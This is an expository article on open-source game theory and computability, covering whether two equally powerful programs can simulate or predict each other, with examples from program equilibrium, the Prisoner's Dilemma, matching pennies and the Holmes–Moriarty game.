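# Can an agent simulate an equally powerful agent, and what can it learn from partial observation?

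## What does it mean to simulate another agent, and when are two agents equally powerful?

Game theory studies decisions in which each party's outcome depends on what the others choose. In one branch, the parties are computer programs that can read each other's code before acting. Suppose programs A and B each receive the other's full text as input and must then return an action. If B does not randomise, its action depends only on its own text and A's, so it seems that A could work out what B will do. But B is in the same position, and if each tries to work out the other's action before choosing its own, it is not obvious that either will ever act.

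In this setting, an agent is a procedure that takes information as input and returns an action. *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (Rubinstein, 1998) first considers letting a type of player be any rule that assigns an action to each type of opponent. This leads to a contradiction, because with two actions and *n* types there would be 2^*n* such rules, each of them a type, and no number *n*, finite or infinite, equals 2^*n*. The book therefore defines a player as an algorithm with a finite description, which takes the finite description of the opponent's algorithm as input and returns an action.

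### Description, simulation and prediction

Holding a description of an agent means having its complete text. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) credits John von Neumann with observing that a program is both a set of instructions for a computer to carry out and a file that other programs can read and compare. An agent with a description of its opponent can use it purely as a file, for example by counting the characters or checking whether they match some other text, without running any of its instructions.

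To simulate an agent is to run its procedure step by step and read off its action. The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine, a device with finitely many internal states that reads and writes symbols, one at a time, on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine takes the description of any machine *m* and any input *x*, follows *m*'s instructions, and produces the output that *m* gives on *x*. If *m* never stops on *x*, neither does the universal machine. A simulation also needs the right input. To learn how program B acts against program A, one must run B on A's text, because B may act differently towards a third program.

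Predicting an agent means correctly stating what it will do, whether by simulation or by another method. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives the simplest case where another method does better, a two-line program called CooperateBot that ignores its input and returns "cooperate". Reading the code is enough to know what it does against every possible opponent, including those it has never been run against. Similarly, running a program that counts to a trillion and then cooperates takes at least a trillion steps, but a short argument from its code shows that it will cooperate. The other agents that Critch and colleagues study use this kind of reasoning, searching for a formal proof of what the opponent will do. The two methods are not perfectly distinct, because a completed simulation is itself a computational proof of how the simulated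 program behaves, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out. However, such a proof may be far longer than necessary.

### Two senses of equal power

Two agents with limited resources are equally powerful if they have the same maximum number of elementary steps and the same maximum amount of memory. Chen, Tang and Wang model agents this way in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, restricting their running time and storage space. Steps are a better unit than seconds because programs with the same time to compute have unequal power if some run on faster computers, as in a contest Howard (1988) imagines in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

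For idealised agents, which have no such limits, equal power means belonging to the same class of computation. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no tape to write on, belongs to a weaker class than a Turing machine. Nachbar and Zame report in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that most work on computation in repeated games has used finite automata as its standard, which they contrast with Turing machines. The class of Turing machines does not depend on the choice of programming language. Rubinstein recounts that mathematicians have proposed many definitions of computation, all of which have turned out to be equivalent. Church's thesis is the claim that these definitions capture the ordinary idea of a calculation. Two Turing machines are equally powerful in this sense even if one takes a second to do a task and the other takes a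 century.

A budget is an upper limit on computation, and an agent may use much less on any one decision. CooperateBot with a budget of a million steps still answers almost at once. The proof-searching agents of Critch and colleagues go through candidate proofs up to a fixed length, stop at the first valid one, and reach the limit only if they find none. Two agents with identical budgets can therefore use very different amounts of computation on the same decision, and the computation needed to simulate an agent depends on how much it actually uses, not on its budget. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (Halpern and Pass, 2019) has each player choose a Turing machine and lets the machine's computation lower the player's utility (the number that measures how good an outcome is for that player), which gives the player a reason to limit computation that a budget alone does not.

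### Two games

Two small games serve as test cases. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player cooperates (C) or defects (D) without first seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who chooses the row.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **D** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player always scores 1 more by defecting than by cooperating: 3 rather than 2 if the other player cooperates, and 0 rather than −1 if the other defects. Yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The same conflict arises with any payoffs that rank a player's outcomes in this order, from best to worst: defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone.

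A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. Mutual defection is the only one in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because in every other cell of the table some player gains 1 by switching from C to D.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the mismatcher if their choices agree, and loses 1 if they differ. No pair of definite choices is a Nash equilibrium, because the loser would do better by switching sides. There is an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each player draws an action from a probability distribution. If the mismatcher shows heads with probability *q*, the matcher expects to win 2*q* − 1 by showing heads and 1 − 2*q* by showing tails. Unless *q* is one half, one side is strictly better for the matcher, and if the matcher shows it with certainty, the mismatcher does best by showing the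 opposite side with certainty. The same reasoning applies with the roles exchanged, so in the only equilibrium both players show heads with probability one half, and each expects to win 0.

In matching pennies, a player loses if the opponent can predict its choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, a player may want the opponent to predict that it will cooperate, if the opponent will cooperate only when it expects cooperation.

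A correct prediction of a mixed strategy gives the probability of each action, not the action that will be played. For a player who tosses a fair coin, the correct prediction is "heads with probability one half". Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, formalize this by treating every program as deterministic, with a sequence of random numbers as part of its input. A simulator that lacks the opponent's sequence can run the opponent on a fresh one. The simulated action is then drawn from the right distribution, but it may differ from the real action. If both programs share a sequence, the two actions can be made to agree.

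### Program games

In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the text of the other player's program as input and outputs an action in an underlying ordinary game. If the players submit *p*₁ and *p*₂, the actions are *p*₁(*p*₂) and *p*₂(*p*₁), and player 1 receives *u*₁(*p*₁(*p*₂), *p*₂(*p*₁)), where *u*₁ is player 1's payoff function in the underlying game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own program. The players make no further choices after submitting their programs.

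Preston McAfee set out the idea in 1984 in an unpublished article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Howard arrived at it independently and learned of McAfee's article only when his own was about to go to print. He took from the game theorist Ken Binmore the suggestion of studying players whose Gödel numbers, which encode their entire programs, are written on their foreheads. Rubinstein's 1998 book has a section on the subject, and Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further. Critch and colleagues call the wider field open-source game theory, and include in it the question of what particular programs do when they interact, whether or not the people who wrote them are in equilibrium.

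All of this work assumes that the programs know a great deal. In *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, Canning (1992) assumes that the algorithms are common knowledge, so each agent knows both algorithms, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Rubinstein stresses that even the basic assumption is strong. In an ordinary equilibrium, a player knows what the others do, probably from having watched a settled pattern of play. In a program game, the player's program has access to how the opponent decides, including in situations that have never arisen.

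The definition also gives no payoff if a program runs forever or returns something that is not an action. Tennenholtz avoids this problem by using a programming language without loops, so that every program stops. Howard limits the time or number of steps. Rubinstein gives each player a default action for such cases, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows this too, with defection as a possible default. Duclaux and colleagues allow only collections of programs in which every program halts against every other.

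The oldest program that cooperates in equilibrium cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds it in all four of the founding works, and later authors call it CliqueBot. If both players submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and each player earns 2. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched earns at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch.

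Writing such a program takes some ingenuity if the program isn't given its own text. As Rubinstein notes, it cannot contain a complete copy of itself for comparison, because the whole program has more symbols than any text inside it. Howard's solution is a 37-line program in BASIC. The first 18 lines are instructions, the next 18 store the text of those instructions as data, and the last line marks the end. The program compares the opponent's first 18 lines with the stored data, compares the next 18 with the same data with the word "DATA" added before each line, and then checks the last line. Programs that can reproduce their own source code in this way are called quines. Because they exist, whether the rules of a program game supply each program with its own code is a matter of convenience.

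CliqueBot has a description of its opponent but never runs it. When the opponent's text matches its own, it does not need to, because identical programs given identical inputs return identical actions. When the texts differ, it learns nothing about what the opponent will do. Howard noted that inserting a few extra spaces and adjusting the stored text to match produces a new program that cooperates with its own copies but defects against the original. He suggested comparing only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that programs that differ elsewhere could still cooperate, but cooperation would still depend on how that subroutine is written. To respond to an opponent's behavior regardless of how the opponent is written, an agent has to predict that behavior.

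### Three obstacles, and less than full information

The worry about two agents predicting each other combines three separate obstacles. The first is infinite regress. If A decides by running B and B decides by running A, each run requires another, and the process never ends. The second is limited resources, since even a simulation that would eventually end may need more steps or memory than the simulator has. The third is contradiction, which can arise when an agent is able to work out what was predicted about it and do the opposite, making the prediction false. More steps or memory would directly help only with the second obstacle.

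Outside program games, agents rarely have each other's full text. Partial observation is any information about another agent that does not fully determine its procedure, such as its past actions, its results on some tests, or a score for how similar it is to the observer. Duclaux and colleagues generalize this idea by giving each program a belief instead of the opponent's text. The belief is a probability distribution over the programs that the opponent might be. A transparency map determines which belief a program receives for each actual opponent. If the map always puts all the probability on the true opponent, the result is an ordinary program game. If it gives the same belief for every opponent, the program learns nothing, and its player is in effect choosing an action in the underlying game. Intermediate cases include an AI model that others can question but not inspect internally, and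 agents that know little more than that they come from the same family of models.

The value of such information depends on which possibilities it leaves open. Suppose A knows that its opponent always cooperates, always defects, or is CliqueBot, and A has seen it defect against some unrelated program. A can rule out the unconditional cooperator but still can't tell whether the opponent always defects or is CliqueBot, because both defect against every unrelated program and differ only in that CliqueBot cooperates with CliqueBot. If A is itself CliqueBot, it needs to know which of the two it is facing.

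## Why can two equally powerful agents not run each other in full?

### A program that copies its opponent

The simplest way for a program to respond to an opponent's behavior is to run the opponent and do what it does. A program that does this, which we can call Copy, takes the opponent's text as input, runs the opponent on Copy's own text, and returns the resulting action. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, describe this as an instantaneous version of tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then repeats the opponent's last move.

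Copy does well against simple opponents. CooperateBot cooperates in the simulation, so Copy cooperates. CliqueBot defects because Copy's text differs from its own, so Copy defects. As long as neither program randomises, Copy never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Now suppose both players submit Copy. Player 1's program receives Copy's text as its input and must first run Copy on that text. This second run is the same program with the same input, so it reaches the same instruction and starts a third.

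```
Copy(Copy)              call 1 needs the result of call 2
  Copy(Copy)            call 2 needs the result of call 3
    Copy(Copy)          call 3 needs the result of call 4
      ...
```

None of these calls ever returns. Suppose one did, after *n* steps. It could return only after the call inside it had returned, and the inner call started later, so the inner call took fewer than *n* steps. But the inner call runs the same program on the same input, so it must also take exactly *n* steps, which is a contradiction. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point to this regress as the reason the seemingly natural strategy of simulating the opponent with one's own code as input fails when two such agents meet.

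If both programs cooperated, each would be doing what the other does, and the same is true if both defected. Both outcomes are consistent fixed points, but Copy reaches neither. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge proposed looking for such fixed points directly instead of running the programs. Barasz and colleagues object that many interesting cases have several fixed points or none, so the proposal is not an algorithm that settles on an action.

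Giving up the full run makes it easy to end the chain, because some run can then return an action without running its opponent. A program could detect that it is about to repeat a call already in progress and cooperate instead. Or it could cooperate with some small probability at the start of every call without running anything, which is the repair that Kovarik and colleagues describe.

### Running time and memory

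The regress does not depend on copying. Let A and B be any two programs, let *T*_A be the number of steps that A takes when its input is B's text, and let *T*_B be the number that B takes when its input is A's text. Suppose A's run includes a complete run of B on A's text. A spends *c* steps on each step of B that it simulates, and *h* further steps on everything else, such as reading the result and returning an action of its own. Suppose B treats A in the same way. Then

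*T*_A ≥ *c*·*T*_B + *h*

*T*_B ≥ *c*·*T*_A + *h*

Adding the two lines gives *T*_A + *T*_B ≥ *c*(*T*_A + *T*_B) + 2*h*. If *c* and *h* are both at least 1, the right side is always larger than the left, so no finite running times satisfy both lines. For example, with *c* = 1 and *h* = 1, if A took 1,000 steps, B would take at least 1,001, so A would take at least 1,002, and so on.

This argument holds whatever the agents' budgets are. Two agents cannot run each other in full even if both have enormous budgets, or if one has a thousand times the other's. Equal power matters only if the simulation runs one way.

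Even if their overheads differ, two agents cannot run each other in full when A spends *c*_A steps per simulated step of B, B spends *c*_B steps per simulated step of A, and *c*_A·*c*_B is at least 1. Adding agents does not help. If A runs B, B runs C and C runs A, each must take longer than the agent it runs, so A would have to take longer than itself, which is impossible.

Both inequalities could hold if the overhead were below 1. With *c* = ½ and *h* = 10, they hold if each program takes 20 steps. But complete nested runs could not achieve this. Of A's 20 steps, 10 would be its own, 5 would simulate B's own steps, 2.5 would simulate those of the A inside B, and so on, until entire runs had to fit into a fraction of a single step. An agent can predict its opponent's action in fewer steps than the opponent takes, but it does so without running the opponent in full. For example, it can read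 a program that counts to a trillion and then cooperates, and predict cooperation without doing the count.

The inequalities also assume that the innermost runs are the same as the outermost ones. If B instead runs A against some third program, the chain can end. Suppose B checks whether Copy cooperates with CooperateBot. When Copy faces B, it runs B, which runs Copy on CooperateBot's text. That run of Copy runs CooperateBot, which cooperates at once, and all the calls return. Barasz and colleagues let their agents consult the opponent's behavior towards third parties, but require the third parties to be simpler agents to avoid a regress.

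A similar argument applies to memory. Let *S*_A and *S*_B be the largest numbers of memory cells that the two programs use. While A runs B, it has to store B's current state, which takes up to *S*_B cells, and it needs *m* more cells for its own data, such as what to do when B's action comes back. So *S*_A ≥ *S*_B + *m*, and if B runs A in full, *S*_B ≥ *S*_A + *m*. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2*m*, which is false if *m* is at least 1. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* makes the general point that no finite system can contain itself as a proper part.

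This argument is a little weaker than the one about time. It assumes that A cannot compress B's state into fewer cells than B uses, and that *m* is more than 0. Copy is a borderline case for the second assumption. After calling its opponent, Copy only has to pass on the answer, so a well-designed programming language can discard the outer call before starting the inner one. Copy against Copy then runs forever in a fixed amount of memory. A program that has work left to do after the simulation normally stores a record of that work for every call in the chain, and eventually fills its memory. Neither kind of program ever returns an action.

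### Equal budgets, unequal use

If A completes a full run of B, then *T*_A is greater than *T*_B. So at most one of the two agents can run the other in full, and it must be the one that takes more steps. Two agents with the same budget can still take very different numbers of steps, so one may be able to run the other in full.

Suppose each agent may use up to 1,000,000 steps, and A needs 3 steps to simulate each step of B, plus 1,000 steps of its own. If B uses all 1,000,000 steps, A needs 3,001,000 and cannot finish. Even a perfectly efficient simulator, with *c* = 1, would need 1,001,000 steps, which is still too many. But if B stops after 200,000 steps, A needs only 601,000 and can finish. The longest run of B that A can simulate in full is (1,000,000 − 1,000)/3 = 333,000 steps.

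Memory works the same way. If both agents have 10,000 cells and A needs 500 for itself, A can run any B that uses at most 9,500 cells, if A can store B's state without extra space.

A does not need to know in advance whether B will finish within the limit. It can count steps as it runs B and stop at the limit. If B has not finished by then, A has learned only that B takes more than 333,000 steps, not whether B will cooperate.

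This gives B some control over whether A can simulate it. In matching pennies, a deterministic B could prevent A from simulating it by counting to 400,000 before choosing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B may prefer to choose quickly. If A is a version of Copy that defects when it runs out of steps, B earns 2 by cooperating early but −1 by cooperating only after 400,000 steps. Where computation itself lowers a player's utility, as in Halpern and Pass's model, the delay also reduces B's utility directly.

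### The overhead of simulation

The figure of 3 steps per simulated step was arbitrary. The actual overhead depends on the machines involved. The classic result, in Hennie and Stearns, *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines* (1966), covers the simulation of machines with any fixed number of tapes, each with its own reading head.

Hartmanis and Stearns showed that a simulator with one tape needs at most about the square of the original running time, and Hennie showed that some two-tape computations do require the square when moved to one tape. Hennie and Stearns later showed that a simulator with two tapes can be much faster. For *n* greater than 1, it can imitate *n* steps of a machine in at most *a*·*n*·log₂*n* steps, where *a* depends on the simulated machine but not on *n*.

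The simulated machine's heads move independently, but the simulator stores the contents of all the tapes side by side on a single tape with a single head. After each simulated step, it therefore shifts the contents of each stored tape to bring the next symbol to be read under that head. If it shifted the entire contents of every tape each time, simulating *n* steps could take around *n*² steps.

To avoid this, Hennie and Stearns divide the storage on either side of the head into blocks of size 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with spare room in each block, so that most shifts disturb only the nearest blocks. A shift that reaches as far as block *i* takes at most a constant times 2^*i* steps, and there can be at most *n*/2^(*i*−2) such shifts in *n* simulated steps. The shifts for each block therefore take at most a constant times *n* steps in total. The simulation uses only about log₂*n* + 2 blocks,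 which gives the factor of log₂*n*.

The difference is large in practice. With the constants set to 1 for illustration, simulating a million steps takes a trillion steps if the simulation time grows as *n*², and about 20 million if it grows as *n*·log₂*n*. With a budget of a million steps, a simulator could complete a run of 1,000 steps in the first case and about 62,700 in the second.

The logarithm comes from having fewer tapes than the simulated machine. In the same article, Hennie and Stearns describe a single machine, with tapes to spare, that can simulate any two-tape machine from its description. It needs a fixed number of steps to prepare and then at most a fixed number per simulated step, though both numbers depend on which machine it is simulating. This is the overhead of *c* and *h* assumed above. (They have this machine do the opposite of whatever it simulates, to prove that some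 computations need more time than others.)

They also rely on rebuilding a machine so that each new step does the work of several old ones. The overhead then appears to fall below 1 because the new steps are counted on a different, more elaborate machine. If both agents run on the same machine and their steps are counted on it, the saving disappears.

These results help determine the longest-running opponent an agent can simulate. Mutual simulation remains impossible even when the overhead is as low as *c* = 1.

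### Containing a description

The same argument, applied to texts, seems to show that no two programs can each contain the other's text. If A contains all of B's text plus something else, A must be longer than B, and if B contains all of A's text plus something else, B must be longer than A.

In the sense that matters for an agent, this is wrong. One can write a program in Python that prints a program in Java, which in turn prints the original Python program. Each has access to the complete text of the other, and the reason that this is possible is that a program can produce a text without storing all of it. Howard's 37-line program relied on the same trick, and in Python two lines are enough for a program that prints itself:

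```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores text under the name *s*. The second line inserts *s* into itself and prints the result. In the stored text, `%r` marks where a copy of *s* in quotation marks goes, `\n` stands for a new line, and `%%` becomes a single percent sign. The program therefore prints `s = `, the stored text in quotation marks, and then `print(s % s)` on a new line, which is the program's own code.

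The code uses the stored text twice, once as a template and once as what it inserts into that template, so the stored text does not have to contain a copy of itself.

A theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938, his second recursion theorem, extends this from printing to any computation. In the version given by Moschovakis, in *Kleene's amazing second recursion theorem*, for every computable function *f* of two inputs there is a program *z* such that, for every *x*,

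*z*(*x*) = *f*(*z*, *x*).

On the right-hand side, *z* stands for the program's own text. To construct *z*, one can take a self-printing program and have it pass its text to *f* together with *x* instead of printing it. Informally, as Keller puts it in *The Recursion Theorem* (2010), a program can have access to its own code.

Different choices of *f* give several of the programs discussed here. If *f* prints its first input, *z* prints itself. If *f* compares its two inputs and cooperates when they match, *z* is CliqueBot. If *f* runs its second input on its first, *z* is Copy, which still runs forever against itself.

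The inequalities don't rule out self-description, because they assume that containing an agent means running it. A one-line program may take a trillion steps to run, so storing its text can take far less computation than running it. It is also possible to prove things about a program from its text without running it.

According to *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, a finite system can contain a description of itself that somebody else has supplied and use it to simulate itself, but in general it cannot work out that description by inspecting itself. This is not an obstacle in a program game, because either the rules supply the description or the programmer builds it in.

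### Simulating an earlier moment

A computer can even simulate a world that contains the computer itself. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, considers a world made up of a computer and its surroundings. A function *g*(*t*, *w*, *n*) gives the state of everything at time *t*, where *w* is the initial state of the surroundings and *n* is the program the computer starts with. He assumes that *g* is computable, that the computer can run any program, and that its memory can be extended by any finite amount as needed.

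Wolpert notes that the computer would seem never to finish simulating its own future, because it would have to simulate a copy of itself simulating a copy of itself, and so on. He answers this objection with the recursion theorem. For a fixed time *t*, let *f*(*n*, *w*) = *g*(*t*, *w*, *n*). The theorem then supplies a program *n*\* that, given *w*, outputs *g*(*t*, *w*, *n*\*), the state at time *t* of the entire world, including the computer running *n*\*. Since *g* always returns a value, the program always stops.

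However, the computer can only finish after *t*. If it had finished by then, its memory at *t* would have to contain a complete description of itself as well as a description of the surroundings. If the surroundings have more than one possible state, the memory would have to be longer than itself, which is impossible.

One of Wolpert's examples shows how the regress disappears. Somebody loads *w* into the computer and then isolates the computer. Until time *t*, it only counts, so its own state at *t* is easy to describe. It holds *w*, and its counter reads *t*. After *t*, the computer uses *w* to calculate what had happened to its surroundings by then, and adds the description of its own state at *t*. The output is the full state of the world at *t*, though it arrives after *t*. Wolpert concedes that this is a mild form of cheating, because the computer puts off the real work until *t* has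 passed, but he argues that one can nest the procedure inside itself so that the computer simulates its surroundings all along.

He also has to isolate the computer. Otherwise it could wait until time *t* and write down what it sees around it, which would be observing the world instead of predicting it.

Self-simulation of this kind drops the assumptions that the inner run is complete and that memory has a fixed limit. Dropping the first matters more for agents, because an agent acts at the end of its run. An agent could use the method to reconstruct its own earlier states, but never to learn its action before taking it.

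Two agents, A and B, could likewise each simulate the first 1,000 steps of the other. This only requires each agent to take some finite number of steps that is at least 1,000*c* + *h*. But then both take more than 1,000 steps, so neither simulation reaches the other agent's action.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Game theorists encountered a similar regress before anyone studied program games. If A does not know B's payoffs, A's choice depends on what A believes about them. It also depends on what A believes about B's beliefs about A's payoffs, since B's beliefs affect what B will do. The next level is what A believes about B's beliefs about A's beliefs, and the levels continue without end. If A had to work through them one at a time before acting, it would never act.

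Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, found a way to represent all of these beliefs at once. Players in his theory may be uncertain about each other's payoffs, available strategies or information. For most of the article, he assumes that their beliefs are consistent, meaning that they can all be derived from a single basic probability distribution by conditioning on what each player knows. The later literature assigns each player a type, which fixes the player's payoffs and beliefs about the other players' types.

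A small example shows how much this can compress. Suppose each player is either selfish, with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs given earlier, or friendly, with payoffs that rank mutual cooperation above defecting alone. Each player knows their own type, and both know that the types are drawn with these probabilities:

| | B friendly | B selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **A friendly** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **A selfish** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

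If A is friendly, A gives probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 to B being friendly. A friendly B gives probability 0.8 to A being friendly, and a selfish B gives it 0.2, so A's expectation of the probability B assigns is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. At the next level, A's expectation of B's expectation of the probability that A gives to B being friendly is 0.608. Every higher level can be calculated from the same four numbers.

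A finite model can represent the endless hierarchy because a type's beliefs refer back to types already in the table. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that mathematicians can also work with the infinite hierarchies themselves. Those are much harder to use when analyzing a particular game, which is a large part of the appeal of Harsanyi's approach.

This example drops the assumption that each level requires a separate computation carried out inside the one before, so neither player runs the other. But the table alone doesn't determine what either player will do. Working that out means finding an equilibrium, a choice of action for each of the four types such that no type could do better by switching. Someone still has to calculate it by solving for all the actions together.

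A compact description of the beliefs does not show that a player with limited resources could arrive at them. Kets (2014) observes in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information* that the standard framework models players as if they had an infinite depth of reasoning. She generalises Harsanyi's types to include players whose reasoning about each other stops after finitely many levels.

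## Can two agents each predict the other without error?

When Copy faces Copy, neither program returns an action. Yet if each predicted that the other would cooperate, both would be right. Whether correct predictions exist is a separate question from how an agent could compute them. To study only whether they exist, suppose that each agent is given a prediction of the other's action and responds by a fixed rule. A fixed point is a pair of actions in which each agent's action is its response to a correct prediction of the other's.

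### Response rules and fixed points

With two actions there are four possible rules: always take the first action, always take the second, copy the predicted action, or do the opposite. Let *f* be A's rule and *g* be B's. If A does *a*, B does *b* and both predictions are correct, then *a* = *f*(*b*) and *b* = *g*(*a*), so

*a* = *f*(*g*(*a*)).

If both agents copy, this becomes *a* = *a*, which either action satisfies. Two copiers in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore have two fixed points, mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

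In matching pennies, the matcher does best by copying the action it expects from the other player, and the mismatcher does best by doing the opposite. The equation then has no solution, because *a* would have to be its own opposite.

The table gives the number of fixed points for each combination of rules.

| | B's action is constant | B copies | B does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's action is constant** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
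| **A copies** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **A does the opposite** | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Two agents that each do the opposite of what they expect the other to do can both predict correctly if they take different actions. This gives two fixed points, one for each way of assigning the two actions. Error-free mutual prediction is contradictory only when one agent copies the action it predicts and the other does the opposite. The contradiction does not depend on computing steps or memory, so faster computers would not remove it.

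If each player responds to a correct prediction with the action that maximizes its own payoff, the fixed points are exactly the Nash equilibria. The only fixed point for such players in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore mutual defection.

### Holmes and Moriarty

The economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated the problem in 1928 with a Sherlock Holmes story. As Futility Closet's *A Game Afoot* (2018) retells it, Holmes is fleeing London with Moriarty in pursuit. Both are heading for Dover, where Holmes hopes to escape to the continent, and the only stop on the way is Canterbury. If they get off at the same station, Moriarty will kill Holmes. If Holmes expects Moriarty to go to Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty should expect this and get off there too, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on.

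Morgenstern returned to the case in 1935, in a passage that *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) quotes. He wrote that only an arbitrary decision, never knowledge, could break the chain, and that the other party would have to foresee that decision too. He concluded that unlimited foresight was incompatible with economic equilibrium.

In 1944 Morgenstern and John von Neumann treated the story as a game in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They gave Moriarty these payoffs, and Holmes the same numbers with the signs reversed:

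| | Holmes to Dover | Holmes to Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty to Dover** | 100 | 0 |
| **Moriarty to Canterbury** | −50 | 100 |

No pair of definite choices is a fixed point. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* considers the case where both men toss fair coins, in which Holmes dies with probability one half and has an expected payoff of −37.5. A pair of fair coin tosses is not a fixed point either. If Moriarty correctly predicts that Holmes will toss a fair coin, he expects 50 from going to Dover and 25 from stopping at Canterbury, so he will go to Dover with certainty.

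Each man can choose odds that the other cannot exploit, even if he predicts them. If Holmes goes to Dover with probability *q*, Moriarty expects 100*q* from Dover and 100 − 150*q* from Canterbury, which are equal when *q* = 0.4. If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability *p*, Holmes expects to lose 150*p* − 50 at Dover and 100 − 100*p* at Canterbury, which are equal when *p* = 0.6. When both use these odds, neither can gain by changing his own. They meet with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and Moriarty's expected payoff is 40.

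This answers Morgenstern's 1935 objection. Each man can predict the other's odds perfectly, but not the result of the other's random draw. Each could also publish his own odds without giving the other a reason to change. Moriarty's best guess is that Holmes will get off at Canterbury, and it is wrong 40% of the time.

However, the calculation does not explain why Holmes would randomise in these proportions. Given Moriarty's odds, Holmes expects to lose 40 at either station, so choosing 0.4 is no better for him than choosing any other probability. It is special only because Moriarty could exploit any other probability that he predicted.

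### When probabilities restore a fixed point

In matching pennies, the rules "copy" and "do the opposite" also have a fixed point when they apply to probabilities. If the matcher predicts that the mismatcher will show heads with probability *q*, it shows heads with probability *q* too, and the mismatcher then shows heads with probability 1 − *q*. The matcher's prediction is correct only if *q* = 1 − *q*, so *q* is one half.

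John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. For two players with two actions each, a square shows why, with one player's probability along the bottom and the other's up the side. Where a player's best response jumps from one action to the other, every mixture of the two is equally good, so the graph of that player's best responses has no gap. One player's graph runs from the left side of the square to the right, and the other's from bottom to top, so they must cross at an equilibrium.

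This depends on agents' responses changing without sudden jumps, but responses can jump. The philosopher Michael Scriven, in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), raises this objection to Herbert Simon's result that a published election forecast can be correct even though voters react to it. Suppose 55% of voters favor a candidate, but voters making up 10 percentage points of that support will desert if a forecast shows the candidate winning. The candidate gets 45% if the forecast is above 50% and 55% if it is 50% or lower, so no published forecast can be correct. If only 3 points' worth of voters would desert, a forecast of 52% would be correct.

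Scriven also claims that an agent can falsify predictions of its odds as easily as predictions of single choices. If the prediction is that it will choose from the first half of its options *r*% of the time, it can do so (100 − *r*)% of the time. But this rule has a fixed point at 50, where the prediction comes true. To falsify every prediction of its odds, the agent needs a rule with a gap, like the voters'. For example, it could always show heads when the predicted probability of heads is one half or less, and always show tails otherwise. In matching pennies, this rule would gain the agent nothing against a matcher who tosses a fair coin, since the agent wins half the time whatever it does.

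### The diagonal argument

So far the agents have received their predictions from outside. A program can also compute a prediction about itself and then act against it. Suppose somebody claims to have written a program, Predictor, that takes the text of any program and any input, always stops, and correctly reports which action the program returns or that it never returns one. We can then write this program:

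```
Contrarian(opponent):
    p = Predictor(Contrarian's own text, opponent)
    if p is "cooperates":  defect
    otherwise:             cooperate
```

The recursion theorem guarantees that Contrarian can obtain its own text. Since Predictor always stops, Contrarian always returns an action. Contrarian defects if Predictor reports that Contrarian cooperates, and cooperates if Predictor reports anything else. Predictor is wrong about Contrarian in both cases, so no program can do what Predictor was supposed to do.

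This is the diagonal argument, best known for its use on the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop on a given input. The proof is the same except that the contrary program runs forever if it is predicted to stop, and stops if it is predicted to run forever. It goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936–37, although the problem's name dates from the 1950s.

The argument shows that each predictor gets some program wrong, but it does not give a single program that every predictor gets wrong. For any given opponent, either a program that always answers "cooperates" or one that always answers "defects" is right about Contrarian. A more useful predictor could run Predictor on Contrarian and reverse the answer. It would always be right about Contrarian, but it would be wrong about a new program built to do the opposite of what it predicts.

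### Predictors with a deadline

The argument also works when every program has a time limit. Suppose Predictor must answer within *T* steps. Contrarian calls Predictor, reverses the answer and stops, which takes at most *T* + *h* steps, where *h* covers the extra work. If *T* is 1,000,000 and *h* is 1,000, Predictor is wrong about Contrarian, which stops within 1,001,000 steps. This holds whether Predictor runs programs, reads their code or proves things about them, because Contrarian repeats the same calculation.

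The halting problem does not arise for a program that must stop within a known number of steps, because one can always predict what it will do by running it to the deadline. The remaining difficulty is the amount of computation this takes.

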